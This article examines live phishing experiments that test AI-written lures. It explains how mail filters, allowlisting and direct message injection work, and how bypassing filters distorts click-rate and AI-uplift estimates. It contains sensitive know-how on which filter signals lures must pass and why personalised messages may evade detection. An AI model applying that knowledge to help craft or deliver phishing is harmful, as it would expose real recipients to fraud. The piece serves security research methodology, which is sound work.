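# Spam filters, allowlisting and deliverability in live phishing experiments with AI-written email

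## What happens to an email before anyone reads it, and what does allowlisting switch off?

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends an email that appears to come from a trusted person or organisation, and tries to get the recipient to open a link, type in a password, open an attachment or pay money. The deceptive message is called the lure. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each lure to its recipient. In lateral phishing, the lure comes, or appears to come, from an account inside the target organisation. Large employers face phishing constantly. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that phishing campaigns made up 35.2% of roughly 13,000 security incidents at a large public university in 2022 and 2023. One lateral phishing attack there affected seven accounts and took up more than 2,000 hours of staff time. Many organisations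 therefore run phishing simulations, which are harmless campaigns aimed at their own staff, and researchers often use the same tools for experiments.

These experiments usually measure the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a lure. It is easy to record because each recipient can get a unique link and the server logs each visit, though security software sometimes opens the links too. A click is only one step of an attack. Bethany and colleagues separately logged who opened the message, who clicked, who typed data into the linked page and who reported the email. A click rate is also hard to interpret without its denominator. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 lures, the recipients' mail servers accept 900, 600 of those reach the main inbox, and 60 people click. The click rate is then 6% of messages sent, 6.7% of messages accepted and 10% of messages that reached the main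 inbox.

Measuring uplift, the difference AI makes, requires a comparison. Bethany and colleagues gave identical instructions to GPT-4, a large language model (a program that writes text on request), and to a communications professional, then tested both sets of lures on about 9,000 university employees. They concluded that the AI's lures were as effective as the professional's. That is roughly zero uplift over a skilled human writer, but the comparison doesn't show how much AI would help an attacker who writes badly. It also measures only human-stage uplift, the increase in clicks due to AI among messages that have already arrived. End-to-end uplift is the increase due to AI in successful attacks per message sent, or per unit of attacker effort, with defences in place. How much the two differ depends on what a mail system does before anyone sees the message.

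### The route to the mailbox

An email imitating a payroll notice arrives for an employee whose organisation keeps its mail with Microsoft. Microsoft describes the filters in Defender for Office 365 as four phases: checks at the edge of the network, checks on the sender, checks on the content, and protection after delivery. An organisation's configuration can change the email's path, and other providers arrange their systems differently, but most of these kinds of check are common.

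The edge checks rely largely on sender reputation, a mail provider's record of how trustworthy a sending address, domain or server has been. Microsoft refuses mail from servers and domains with a known bad record, and slows down a server that sends many messages in a short time. The company acknowledges that attackers now get past these blocks fairly easily and that the edge stops less traffic than it used to. The text of the payroll notice doesn't affect the result at this stage.

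Authentication comes next and tests whether the mail really comes from the domain it names (the part of an address after the @ sign). SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a public list of the servers that a domain's owner allows to send its mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a cryptographic signature that ties a message to a domain. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) lets the owner tell receivers to require these checks, and ties their results to the domain in the visible "From" line. A pass shows which domain a message came from, but not whether the domain's owner is honest.

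Microsoft then checks for impersonation. One check uses a record of who normally writes to whom to flag a sender who only appears to be a familiar contact. Others look for names and domains that closely resemble protected ones. These checks can catch a fake payroll notice even if it is well written.

Wording starts to matter in the content phase. Machine-learning models check the header, body and links for signs of phishing, and other models analyze the text's structure and how often particular words occur. Administrators can add their own rules, which may also refer to the text. If filters treat AI-written lures differently from human-written ones because of the writing, most of the difference should arise in this phase.

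The same phase covers links and attachments. Microsoft blocks messages that carry known malware or known malicious links. It opens unfamiliar attachments in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can watch what a file does. It also sandboxes a link when an earlier check has found either the link or the message suspicious, so the email's wording indirectly affects whether its links are sandboxed.

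The verdict determines whether the message goes to the main inbox, the junk folder (called spam in Gmail) or quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox. By default, Microsoft quarantines malware and anything it rates "high confidence phishing", and only administrators can manage those messages. It sends messages rated simply "phishing" to the junk folder under its default policy and to quarantine under its stricter presets. Microsoft reports that a user is 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine.

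An email that reaches the inbox may still carry a warning banner. Gmail can mark it as suspicious, and Outlook can show a note that the recipient does not often get email from this sender. The Outlook note depends on the history between the two addresses, so better writing would not remove it.

If the employee opens the link anyway, Microsoft's Safe Links feature checks it once more. Safe Links rewrites the links in a message so that they lead through Microsoft's servers, which compare the address with the latest reputation data before sending the visitor on. Microsoft can also act after delivery. Its zero-hour auto purge feature searches the last 48 hours of delivered mail and moves newly recognised threats to junk or quarantine without notifying the user. It moves phishing messages whether or not the recipient has read them, but moves spam only if it is unread.

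### Accepted and inboxed

A message is accepted once the recipient's mail server has taken it in. Many studies and the logs of most sending systems use the word "delivered" for this, but the word covers several outcomes, including the junk folder. Microsoft, for example, describes one treatment of forged senders as mail "delivered to the mailbox and moved to the Junk Email folder". Senders often get a non-delivery report when a message bounces but normally hear nothing when it lands in junk, so a researcher who relies on the sending log will count a junked lure as a fair test of the recipient.

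Inbox placement means, more narrowly, that a message arrives in the main inbox rather than in junk or quarantine. The pass rate is the share of sent messages that reach the main inbox with filters on. Strictly, both should be reported with the time of measurement, because a lure can be in the inbox at 9 a.m. and gone by noon.

Bethany and colleagues list the university's inbound mail over 90 days, the same length as their phishing exercise. The table below merges a few of their smaller categories.

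| Inbound mail over 90 days | Messages |
|---|---|
| Blocked at the edge | 2,247,769 |
| Total processed | 38,855,303 |
| Delivered | 30,180,782 |
| Handled by forwarding rules | 5,709,107 |
| Blocked as spam | 2,136,707 |
| Blocked as phishing | 752,087 |
| Blocked for malware or malicious links | 17,531 |
| Removed after delivery as phishing | 40,944 |
| Removed after delivery as spam or malware | 8,145 |

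The categories add up to nearly the total only if the 38.9 million excludes the edge blocks and the 30.2 million delivered excludes the removed messages. Even then they fall exactly 10,000 short, which looks like an error in one of the entries.

On that reading, the system eventually identified about 793,000 phishing messages, some 5% of which had already reached a mailbox. The true share of misses must be higher, because phishing that nobody recognised remains among the delivered mail. The university's security team reports a similar proportion from a separate count. Over 60 days, its systems automatically detected 18,693 phishing attempts, while 934 attacks got past the filters and led to incidents. The two counts differ so much in size that they probably use different units.

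Both figures average over whatever attackers happened to send, much of it presumably crude, so neither is the pass rate for a carefully written lure. The table also does not separate delivered mail into inbox and junk. The simulation system bypassed the university's filters for the experiment's own lures.

### Four ways to let a message through

That bypass is an example of allowlisting (also "whitelisting"), which means setting a mail system to let a sender's messages through without some or all filtering. Organisations do this for phishing simulations so that the test emails reach the intended staff. Allowlisting methods differ considerably in how much they switch off, so if a study reports only that its emails were "whitelisted", readers can't tell which protections were still active in the participants' mail system.

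The oldest method is to exempt a sending server by its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. In Gmail, the exemption keeps the server's messages from being marked as spam and applies to an organisation's entire domain, according to Google's *Add IP addresses to allowlists in Gmail*. Google's *Allowlists, denylists, and approved senders* says users are still likely to see a warning banner on these messages.

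Gmail administrators can also exempt a sender by address or domain. Google's *Add custom spam filters to Gmail* explains that a harmful message from an approved sender then goes to the inbox under a banner, "This message wasn't sent to Spam because of your organization's settings." Gmail still blocks the message if it contains a virus or belongs to a larger attack. A stronger version of the setting also hides the warnings. Google's *Control the visibility of warning banners in Gmail* (2023), which introduced that option, suggested using it for anti-phishing training. Two Gmail simulations could therefore both deliver every lure to the inbox, but with a conspicuous warning in only one of them. Their click rates would probably differ for that reason alone.

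Microsoft quarantines messages it classifies as malware or high-confidence phishing, even if the server's IP address is on the allowed list or the sender is on the user's own safe list. A simulation that depends on a server exemption can therefore unintentionally lose some of its lures, and it will tend to lose the ones that look most like phishing. Such exemptions may stop Microsoft from later purging ordinary spam and phishing. Checking links when they are clicked is a separate feature with its own settings.

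A mail-flow rule is an administrator's instruction for all messages that meet some condition, for example that mail from a given source should skip spam filtering. It is more flexible than a server exemption but has the same limit at Microsoft. Customers once used these rules to deliver simulations from outside vendors, but Microsoft told them to move to a dedicated setting because it was about to stop delivering high-confidence phishing regardless of their rules. A mail-flow rule can still get a high-confidence phishing message past Microsoft's spam filter if the organisation routes its incoming mail through another company's filter first. That other filter still applies until someone exempts the simulation there too.

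The dedicated setting goes much further. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* explains that an administrator registers the simulation's sending domain and server, and that the system recognises a simulation by a match on both. For those messages, Microsoft lists the following effects:

- The spam and phishing filters take no action, and the later purge leaves the messages in place.
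- Safe Links still rewrites links but does not block or sandbox them when someone clicks.
- The system does not open attachments in a sandbox.
- A user's report of the message through Outlook's built-in button starts no alert or investigation.
- Malware filtering stays on, both on arrival and after delivery.

This setting also switches off the response to employee reports. In a real attack, one employee's report may lead the security team to delete the phishing email from everyone else's mailbox. Under this setting the email stays there, and colleagues who read their mail later can still click.

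Microsoft does not currently support this setting for simulations sent from within the same organisation, so a lateral phishing study that sends its lures from a genuine internal account has to deliver them some other way.

According to Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ*, Safe Links does not rewrite the links in Microsoft's own phishing simulator, but Google's Chrome browser still blocks some of them with a warning page, and a customer's firewall or web proxy may block others. The FAQ also says that the simulator has no built-in option for adding Outlook's safety tips to a message, though an administrator can add the "External" tag that marks mail from outside. A simulated lure may therefore reach its reader without a cue that a genuine outside message would carry.

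The most complete bypass is what simulation vendors call direct message injection. An administrator authorises the vendor's software to write the lure straight into users' mailboxes. One vendor, KnowBe4, says its version bypasses email filtering rules and removes the need to whitelist simulated phishing emails. According to Google's developer reference for Gmail, inserting a message this way bypasses "most scanning and classification". Sender reputation and authentication normally play no part, because no outside server delivers the message.

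The details still depend on which function the software uses. Google offers another function that imports a message with standard scanning and classification but without the SPF check, so wording could still affect where the message ends up. Some protections also still apply after injection. MetaCompliance's *Microsoft 365 Direct Message Injection Setup Guide* warns that the method does not override policies against downloading images automatically, and that security tools that process mail inside the inbox still need their own exemption.

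## Why do researchers let their own lures past the filters?

Reports of phishing experiments tend to cover allowlisting in a sentence or two. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent lures to 7,741 staff addresses at a German university, including AI-written spear phishing to 3,310 of them. They whitelisted their sending server in the spam filter to keep automated defences from interfering, and they give no other reason. Researchers can have several reasons for a choice like this, and the reasons don't all support the same conclusions.

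### Small samples and uneven losses

If a filter blocks a lure, the researcher learns nothing about how its intended recipient would have responded. Losing that data matters more in a small study. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, calculated that they needed 100 to 125 volunteers to detect a large effect. They recruited 101 and divided them among four kinds of email, with about 25 people for each.

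Suppose filters junk five of the 25 lures in one arm, and 12 of the 20 people who see the lure click on it. The click rate among people who saw the lure is 60%, but a researcher who doesn't know about the five junked messages will record 12 out of 25, or 48%. If the filters junk none of the lures in another arm, the comparison between the two will be off by 12 percentage points.

Recruiting more people makes up for the lost messages but doesn't correct the imbalance between arms. If a filter catches a fifth of the lures in one arm and none in the other, it distorts the results of a study of 10,000 people as badly as those of a study of 50, and the larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the distorted difference.

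Some study designs can tolerate almost no blocked emails. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, ran two simulations on 7,044 email accounts at a German university hospital. The first used 12 emails with different combinations of ten features, such as urgent wording or a personal greeting. The researchers estimated each feature's effect by comparing the emails with and without it, so losing one email to the filter would have disturbed all ten estimates. The hospital's works councils, which represent staff, also required large groups to protect anonymity, and the researchers aimed for at least 100 people in each. When three messages failed to send, two groups fell to 99 and the hospital had to approve the smaller groups.

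However, allowlisting does not guarantee that each group in an experiment receives the same share of its emails. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, delivery reports confirmed that 96% of the AI's personalised lures were delivered but only 80% of its generic ones, even though all came from a whitelisted server. The researchers had collected the addresses from the web and could not check in advance which were still active.

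### Questions about people

Many researchers want to measure how people react to a message, and filters they don't control interfere with that. In their second simulation, Tolsdorf and colleagues tested 11 protections, including delivery to the spam folder, where they deliberately sent the lure for a randomly chosen group. Spam-folder delivery and explicit phishing warnings reduced the rate at which staff filled in and submitted a fake login form by 81% to 94%.

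Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, similarly assigned warnings at random among 14,733 employees of a large company. Three equal groups received the same eight lures. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, and the group with short warnings 1,427 times. A real filter attaches warnings to the emails that look most suspicious, so comparing warned with unwarned emails in ordinary traffic would confuse the effect of the warning with the effect of the email. Researchers need to control the filter's verdict to separate the two.

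This is probably the best reason for allowlisting, but it only covers questions about people. Czybik and colleagues address one such question when they compare personalised with generic lures. But they also want to establish what an attacker could realistically achieve, and the attacker they describe sends email from outside the university and would have to get past the spam filter, which the researchers' server did not have to do. The large effects of junk folders and warnings suggest that this difference could matter a great deal.

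### Borrowed training programmes

Large studies often use a training programme that an organisation already runs, along with its software and settings, so the researchers may have little say over the filter. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the server hosted a commercial platform that the university used for phishing training. The hospital that worked with Tolsdorf and colleagues had planned its own simulation, hired a company to run it and made sure that its systems would not block the emails. The researchers acted as scientific advisers. In *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), an organisation's security team sent the lures as part of a training exercise and gave the researchers anonymous data afterwards.

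Vendors design these platforms assuming that customers will exempt them from filtering, and some organisations have to do so. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) describes the rules of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, which require Google to run a phishing test every year. The programme's guidance requires companies to bypass their technical controls for the test, on the grounds that "Users are the last line of defense and should be tested."

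Researchers let their own lures past the filters largely for convenience, which is a weak scientific justification. Borrowing a platform can also constrain the experiment. The hospital's contractor supported only one style of link, with arbitrary-looking addresses that differed between emails, and Tolsdorf and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their click rates.

### Who has to agree

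An exemption weakens an organisation's defences, so the people responsible for its mail system have to authorise it. In *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm warn that attackers can exploit a broad exemption, and that relaxing the filters for a campaign may violate the organisation's security policy.

The ethics appendix by Czybik and colleagues shows how much approval such a study can involve. Neither the university, TU Braunschweig, nor the researchers' own institute had an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people at American universities. Other bodies took on parts of that role:

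- The data protection officers of both institutions approved the use of personal data, as European privacy law required.
- The university's security officer and its administration, including the presidency, reviewed the study design.
- The personnel council, an elected body that protects working conditions, approved the phishing training and agreed that staff could not withdraw from it.

The researchers announced the training by email but did not say exactly when the lures would come. The lures started a week later and continued for two weeks. A week after the last lure, staff received a message explaining that the exercise was over. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four they considered inappropriate.

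Czybik and colleagues did not ask for individual consent. They argue that staff would have received generic phishing tests anyway, and that the study added little risk. Employees also could not have their data removed afterwards, because that would have required a record of who had clicked, and the personnel council had insisted on anonymous click data so that no employee could face retaliation. The researchers present this as one possible compromise and advise against treating it as a general template.

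The administration and the council required the advance notice as a condition of approval, and the researchers expect that it lowered the click rates. An institution that lets a study bypass its filter may impose other conditions that make the test less like a real attack.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a company told its staff nothing beforehand but debriefed them afterwards and let them opt out, which 14 did. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the company's security chief approved the experiment. Employees knew that the company sometimes ran phishing exercises, but it did not ask them to consent to the study or debrief them.

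Research-ethics guidance allows deception within limits. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) explains that researchers use deception to get unbiased data on attitudes and behaviour, though this somewhat compromises participants' autonomy and informed consent. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* allows it only in studies that carry minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life. *To deceive or not to deceive! Legal implications of phishing covert research* (2013) argues that ethics committees misapply the rules on deception and so hold back security research.

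Lain et al. and Tolsdorf et al. both argue that the risk is low because staff receive real phishing emails anyway. Allowlisting weakens this argument somewhat, because it can deliver lures that the filter would normally have stopped. Falling for a lure can also be unpleasant, even though the link is harmless. Of the 530 hospital employees who fell for a lure and agreed to answer Tolsdorf et al.'s questions, 60% said they had been at least moderately scared and 41% reported shame.

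### Volunteers at many providers

A single organisation can exempt a lure from filtering because its administrators control the mail system for everyone in the study. Volunteers may have accounts at Gmail, Outlook, a university or elsewhere, so no single administrator can exempt the sender for all of them. Asking each volunteer to approve the sender in advance would give the lure away.

Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists. After a review board examined the plan, they told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, and revealed the deception at the end. They wanted to send the comparison arm ordinary spam, but many email programs blocked it in internal tests, so they gradually made the message less suspicious until every program they tested accepted it. As a result, the comparison arm no longer received typical spam. The tests also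 could not guarantee that every volunteer's mail system would treat the message the same way.

Sending the original lures to see whether they get past the filters would involve email companies that never agreed to take part. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) note that security researchers sometimes breach the terms of service of the companies whose products they study. They are more concerned about American fraud law. To prove wire fraud, a prosecutor must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate electronic communication, and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it worked.

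Xiao and colleagues point out that the US Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property. A covert test that reveals how a company's filter works could conceivably fall under that reasoning, even if the researcher steals nothing. The law is unsettled, and universities may discourage a project simply to avoid becoming the test case.

Researchers sometimes test live mail systems. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2024), who sent messages with forged sender addresses to several email providers to measure the providers' protections. The team reported the weaknesses it found to the providers, and its review board exempted the study. The legal risk is therefore a reason to take care and get advice, but it doesn't rule out every filter test.

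Lures can also affect people outside the study. Senders often share servers, so spam reports about a batch of lures could damage the sender reputation of unrelated customers. A company whose name appears in a lure may get worried calls. According to Volkamer and colleagues, a simulation can imitate another company's logo without infringing its trademark only if the organisation runs the campaign entirely in-house. Problems are easier to contain inside one organisation. When a fake message from the chief executive caused confusion at the company Lain and colleagues studied, the company cancelled that lure.

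Some researchers avoid live sending. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate AI-written and real phishing emails instead, citing the "substantial ethical concerns" of testing personalised lures on their actual targets. This removes the delivery problem, but ratings are weaker evidence than clicks of what people do with their own email.

### The case for leaving the filters on

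Volkamer and colleagues make the strongest case against allowlisting. If the filter would have stopped a simulated lure, staff never needed to recognise it, and their reaction is weak evidence of the organisation's exposure. If the lure would have arrived anyway, the exemption was unnecessary and may have weakened the organisation's protection while real attackers were still sending email. And if nearly all lures get through, they argue, the organisation would do better to improve its technical defences than to test its staff.

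Google adds that bypassing defences gives an inaccurate picture of risk and means testers don't have to imitate current attacks. Someone may also forget to remove the exemption afterwards, leaving a gap for attackers. Kathleen Moriarty, writing for RIPE Labs, warns that phishing tests which bypass security controls can create a false sense of security. In research on AI, a study may credit the AI with clicks on messages that filters would have blocked.

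Researchers let their own lures past the filters mainly because nobody knows in advance which ones a filter would stop. That depends on the sender's reputation and the organisation's settings as well as the text, so a lure that one organisation blocks may reach staff at another. Knowing how people react to a lure that arrives is still useful, provided that the researchers describe the result as a response to delivered email.

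Volkamer and colleagues recognise that leaving the filters on also creates a measurement problem. The organiser must know which messages reached which employees, or a junked lure will count as one the recipient resisted. An organisation's mail administrators can often find this out, but researchers who send to volunteers at outside providers usually cannot.

This reply seems sufficient for studies of how people react to different lures, but not for studies that draw conclusions about whole attacks, because those depend on what the filter would have done. Czybik and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the university's filter and threat management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. If the filter normally behaves this way, the exemption probably changed their click rates very little, but researchers would have to check this again for any other mail system or set of lures.

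## How does removing the filter change the effect that a study estimates?

A phishing email succeeds if it reaches the inbox, the recipient clicks, and the click leads to a compromise, such as a stolen password or an infected computer. An attacker's success rate per email sent is therefore a product of three rates:

> successes per email sent = pass rate × click rate in the inbox × compromise rate after a click

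The formula leaves out people who click on a message in the junk folder. It also treats everything after the click as one step, although a compromise can depend on several further conditions, each of which makes it less likely. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2013) explains that a click on a malware link harms an organisation only if the computer has a vulnerability, the malware installs itself quietly, and it can communicate with the attacker.

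Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, tried to measure the whole sequence for ordinary spam. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that was already sending spam for criminals, and redirected the links in some of its messages to harmless imitations of the advertised websites. One campaign, for an online pharmacy, targeted about 347.6 million addresses. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of the messages, which led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy something (0.3% of visits). Another campaign tried to get people to download a program, and 316 of its 3,827 visits (8%) led to someone running it.

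These results don't include the number of messages that reached an inbox, because the researchers didn't know which filters each provider and user had. In their test accounts, 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, while a commercial filter in their department let through 0.131%. If every recipient had had Gmail's filter, about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and the recorded visits would imply a click rate of 44%. With the department's filter, about 455,000 would have reached an inbox, and the click rate would be 2.3%. The estimate of how tempting people found the spam therefore varies almost twentyfold depending on the assumed filter.

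To compare AI with a human writer, divide the AI's success rate by the human's:

> end-to-end ratio = pass ratio × click ratio × compromise ratio

Each ratio is the AI's rate divided by the human's. Allowlisting aims to deliver every lure, so both pass rates are 100% and the pass ratio is one by design. The experiment cannot detect a difference in filtering, however large it would be in a real attack. Most phishing experiments also end at a harmless page, so they don't measure the compromise ratio either. Their click ratio equals the end-to-end ratio only if the pass and compromise ratios in a real attack multiply to one.

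The compromise ratio could easily differ from one. A lure that attracts mildly curious people may collect fewer passwords per click than a lure that convinces people they need to log in. An exemption that hides warning banners or switches off link checks can also raise the click and compromise rates, though it may leave the ratios unchanged if it affects both kinds of lure equally.

### The break-even pass ratio

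Suppose recipients in an allowlisted experiment click on 10% of AI-written lures and 4% of human-written ones, and all clicks are equally dangerous. The click ratio is 2.5. The AI-written lures lose this advantage if they pass a real filter only 40% as often as the human-written ones, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The break-even pass ratio is always one divided by the click ratio.

The table applies some invented pass rates to the same two click rates.

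| AI pass rate | Human pass rate | AI clicks per 1,000 sent | Human clicks per 1,000 sent | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | +60 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | +30 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | +6 |
| 20% | 50% | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 50% | 25% | 50 | 10 | 5.0 | +40 |

When the pass rates are equal, the ratio stays at 2.5 however strict the filter is, but the difference shrinks from 60 clicks per 1,000 emails to 6. A security team that wants to know how many extra incidents AI will cause needs the difference, so a ratio from an allowlisted study is not enough. The allowlisted click rate is still an upper limit on clicks per email sent, since a filter can only remove some of the same lures. But filtering can raise the ratio, as the last row shows.

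A finding of no difference is just as sensitive to the pass ratio. Bethany and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's lures were as effective as a professional's, so the click ratio is near one. The break-even pass ratio is then also near one, and even a small difference in filtering would determine which writer got more clicks per email sent.

Sometimes the click ratio is so low that no realistic pass ratio could make up for it. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, recipients clicked on 24 of 99 accepted spear-phishing emails written by a researcher (24.2%) and 330 of 3,177 written by AI (10.4%). To get as many clicks per email sent, the AI's emails would have to pass a filter about 2.3 times as often as the researcher's, which is impossible if more than 43% of the researcher's emails get through. That threshold is rough because the researcher's click rate comes from only 99 emails. An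 attacker who cares about cost might still prefer the AI even if it gets fewer clicks per email.

Only filter tests can show what the pass ratio is in practice, but even a good filter test does not fully solve the problem.

### Why average rates cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the click rate from an allowlisted study by the pass rate from a filter test gives an estimate of the click rate with the filter in place. This estimate is correct only if the lures that people are more likely to click pass the filter as often as the others.

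Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of an attacker's lures are blatant, meaning they make an alarming demand, and half are bland. The filter lets through 20% of the blatant lures, and 20% of the people who see a blatant lure click on it. It lets through 90% of the bland lures, but only 5% of the people who see those click on them. Per 1,000 emails sent, the blatant half produces 20 clicks and the bland half 22.5, so the true click rate is 4.25%. Multiplying the average pass rate of 55% by the average click rate of 12.5% gives 6.9%, which is too high by more than half.

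The three-rate formula still holds in this example if it uses the click rate among messages that got past the filter. That rate is 7.7%, because most of those messages are bland lures. An allowlisted study measures 12.5%, because it also delivers the blatant lures that the filter would have removed. Removing the filter therefore changes both how many messages people see and the mix of bland and blatant lures.

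Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a general rule for combining two intrusion detection systems, which are programs that look for signs of an attack. The chance that both miss the next attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, a measure of how far the same attacks tend to defeat both. The rule can also be applied to a spam filter and an employee, where the filter misses an email by letting it through and the employee misses it by clicking. In the example, the covariance is about −2.6 percentage points, the difference between the 6.9% given by the product alone and the joint rate of 4.25%.

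The covariance can also be positive. Suppose the lures that tempt 20% of people pass the filter 90% of the time, while those that tempt 5% pass only 20% of the time. The averages are the same as before, but the true rate is now 9.5%. Someone who knows only the averages cannot tell whether the attack succeeds 4.25% or 9.5% of the time.

It is hard to say whether the covariance is more likely to be positive or negative for AI-written lures. Alarming language may attract clicks but also trigger the filter, which would make the covariance negative. But a message that closely resembles ordinary work email might both pass the filter and fool the reader. Czybik and colleagues argue that filters struggle with personalised lures because these resemble legitimate correspondence, which suggests a positive covariance for such lures. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that the covariance is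 zero. They report that in some experiments on redundant software it was much larger than the product of the averages.

The same problem can reverse a comparison between AI and human writers. Suppose the AI produces the original mix of blatant and bland lures, while the human writes only bland ones. In an allowlisted experiment, recipients click on 12.5% of the AI's lures and 5% of the human's, a click ratio of 2.5. In a filter test, 55% of the AI's lures and 90% of the human's get through, a pass ratio of 0.61, which is well above the break-even value of 0.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives the AI a predicted 1.5-fold advantage. With the filter on, however, the AI gets 4.25 clicks per 100 emails sent and the human gets 4.5, so the prediction is wrong even though both studies measured their averages correctly.

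Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each defence separately for each category of attack. Multiplying the pass and click rates for blatant lures, doing the same for bland ones, and averaging the two results gives the correct 4.25%. This works as long as at least one of the two rates is nearly constant within each category. Phishing studies can apply this method by reporting click rates for individual lures or types of lure and running filter tests on the same ones. A single average for "AI-written" emails doesn't give readers the separate rates they need for the calculation.

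### One message or a whole campaign

Attackers often need only one person to click. Verizon used data from ThreatSim, a company that ran phishing campaigns for hire, to estimate that an attacker who sends three emails has a better than 50% chance of getting at least one click, and that one who sends six has about an 80% chance. Independent emails with a click rate of roughly 23% would produce similar figures. Verizon describes getting a click as "the first obstacle for all phishing campaigns", but an email has to get past any spam filter before someone can click on it.

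A filter changes the chance that a campaign gets at least one click, and the size of the change depends on whether it passes or blocks each email independently. Suppose a campaign sends 100 emails, the filter passes 50% of them on average, and 5% of those that arrive are clicked. If the filter treats each email independently, the chance of at least one click is about 92%. If all the emails pass or fail together, the chance is about 50%, because half the time none arrive. The expected number of clicks is 2.5 in both cases, so a study that reports only average rates cannot distinguish them.

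Campaign-wide filtering can also make a large difference in persuasion almost irrelevant. If the click rates are again 10% for AI and 4% for a human, and each writer's campaign of 100 emails has a 50% chance of passing the filter as a whole, the AI has a 50.0% chance of getting at least one click and the human has a 49.2% chance. Either campaign will almost certainly get a click if it arrives, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the filter. With only 10 emails per campaign, the chances are 33% and 17%, so better writing still helps a great deal.

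Real verdicts probably fall between fully independent and fully shared. Microsoft groups malicious emails into campaigns by their source, their recipients and the content, style and tone of the messages. Senders that share an IP address share its reputation, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*. A filter that relies on such signals will often treat related messages alike. Personalising the text makes a campaign's messages less similar, but they can still share other features. Czybik and colleagues note that sender names would have been a reliable signal for filtering their campaign once someone had recognised the pattern.

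Shared verdicts also make filter tests less informative than their sample sizes suggest. Sending 1,000 copies of one lure from one server is closer to running one test than 1,000. The pass rate may be near 0% or 100% and look very precise, yet a second campaign could produce the opposite result.

### When the filters stay on

If an experiment leaves the filters on, they can block most of the emails in one arm, and the difference in delivery then looks like a difference in persuasion. Suppose that people click on 10% of the lures they see, whoever wrote them, and that the filter passes 90% of the AI's lures but 45% of the human's. The study will record 9 clicks per 100 emails sent for the AI and 4.5 for the human. This correctly measures what an attacker would get, but it doesn't show that the AI writes more persuasively.

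Legitimate senders have a similar problem. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, studied how popular email services treated campaign messages during the 2020 US election. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported the result for Gmail and Google's reply that political affiliation does not affect how Gmail classifies mail. Whatever caused the difference, comparing the parties' donations per email sent would have mixed the appeal of their messages with how the filter treated them.

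Uneven delivery also affected the allowlisted experiment by Czybik and colleagues. Mail servers accepted 80.1% of the generic lures written by AI and 88.6% of those written by people, a gap much too large to be chance. Inactive addresses are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had divided most of these recipients between the two arms at random. The AI's generic lures received 18% fewer clicks than the human-written ones per email sent, but only 9% fewer per email accepted, so about half of the apparent gap in clicks comes from delivery. Neither figure is good evidence of a difference in persuasion, because the AI's lures received only 65 clicks and the human-written ones 79.

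The choice of denominator also affects the study's main result. The AI's personalised lures received 3.0 times as many clicks per email sent as the two generic arms combined, and 2.6 times as many per email accepted. The published click rate for personalised AI lures, 10.0%, is a share of emails sent, while the other published rates are shares of emails accepted.

Dividing clicks by the number of messages that reached the inbox, to isolate persuasion, can introduce a new bias because the lure a person is assigned affects whether the message passes the filter. For example, half the participants might work at organisations with strict filters and cautious staff, who click on 5% of the lures they see, while the other half have lenient filters and click on 15%. Suppose the AI's lure and the human's are equally persuasive, but the AI's passes both kinds of filter and the human's passes only the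 lenient kind. The AI's lure then looks worse among inboxed messages, with a click rate of 10% against 15%, but better per email sent, with 10% against 7.5%.

Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, analyses the same error in studies of discrimination. One experiment emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino White names, and also compared how friendly the replies were. Emails from Latino names received fewer replies, so the officials who answered them were no longer comparable with those who answered the other emails. Coppock writes that looking only at replies "de-randomizes" the experiment, and found the error in seven of 20 such experiments on legislators and nine of 29 on employers.

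Coppock describes three ways to respond, and each has an equivalent for phishing:

- Researchers can calculate the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data. In the election study, these limits were −66 and +65 percentage points, too far apart to be useful.
- They can look only at people who would have replied to either name. The phishing equivalent is people whose mail system would have delivered either lure. In the example above, these are the participants with lenient filters, and comparing only them correctly shows no difference. But a real mail log contains only the verdict on the lure that each person was sent, so identifying this group requires an assumption.
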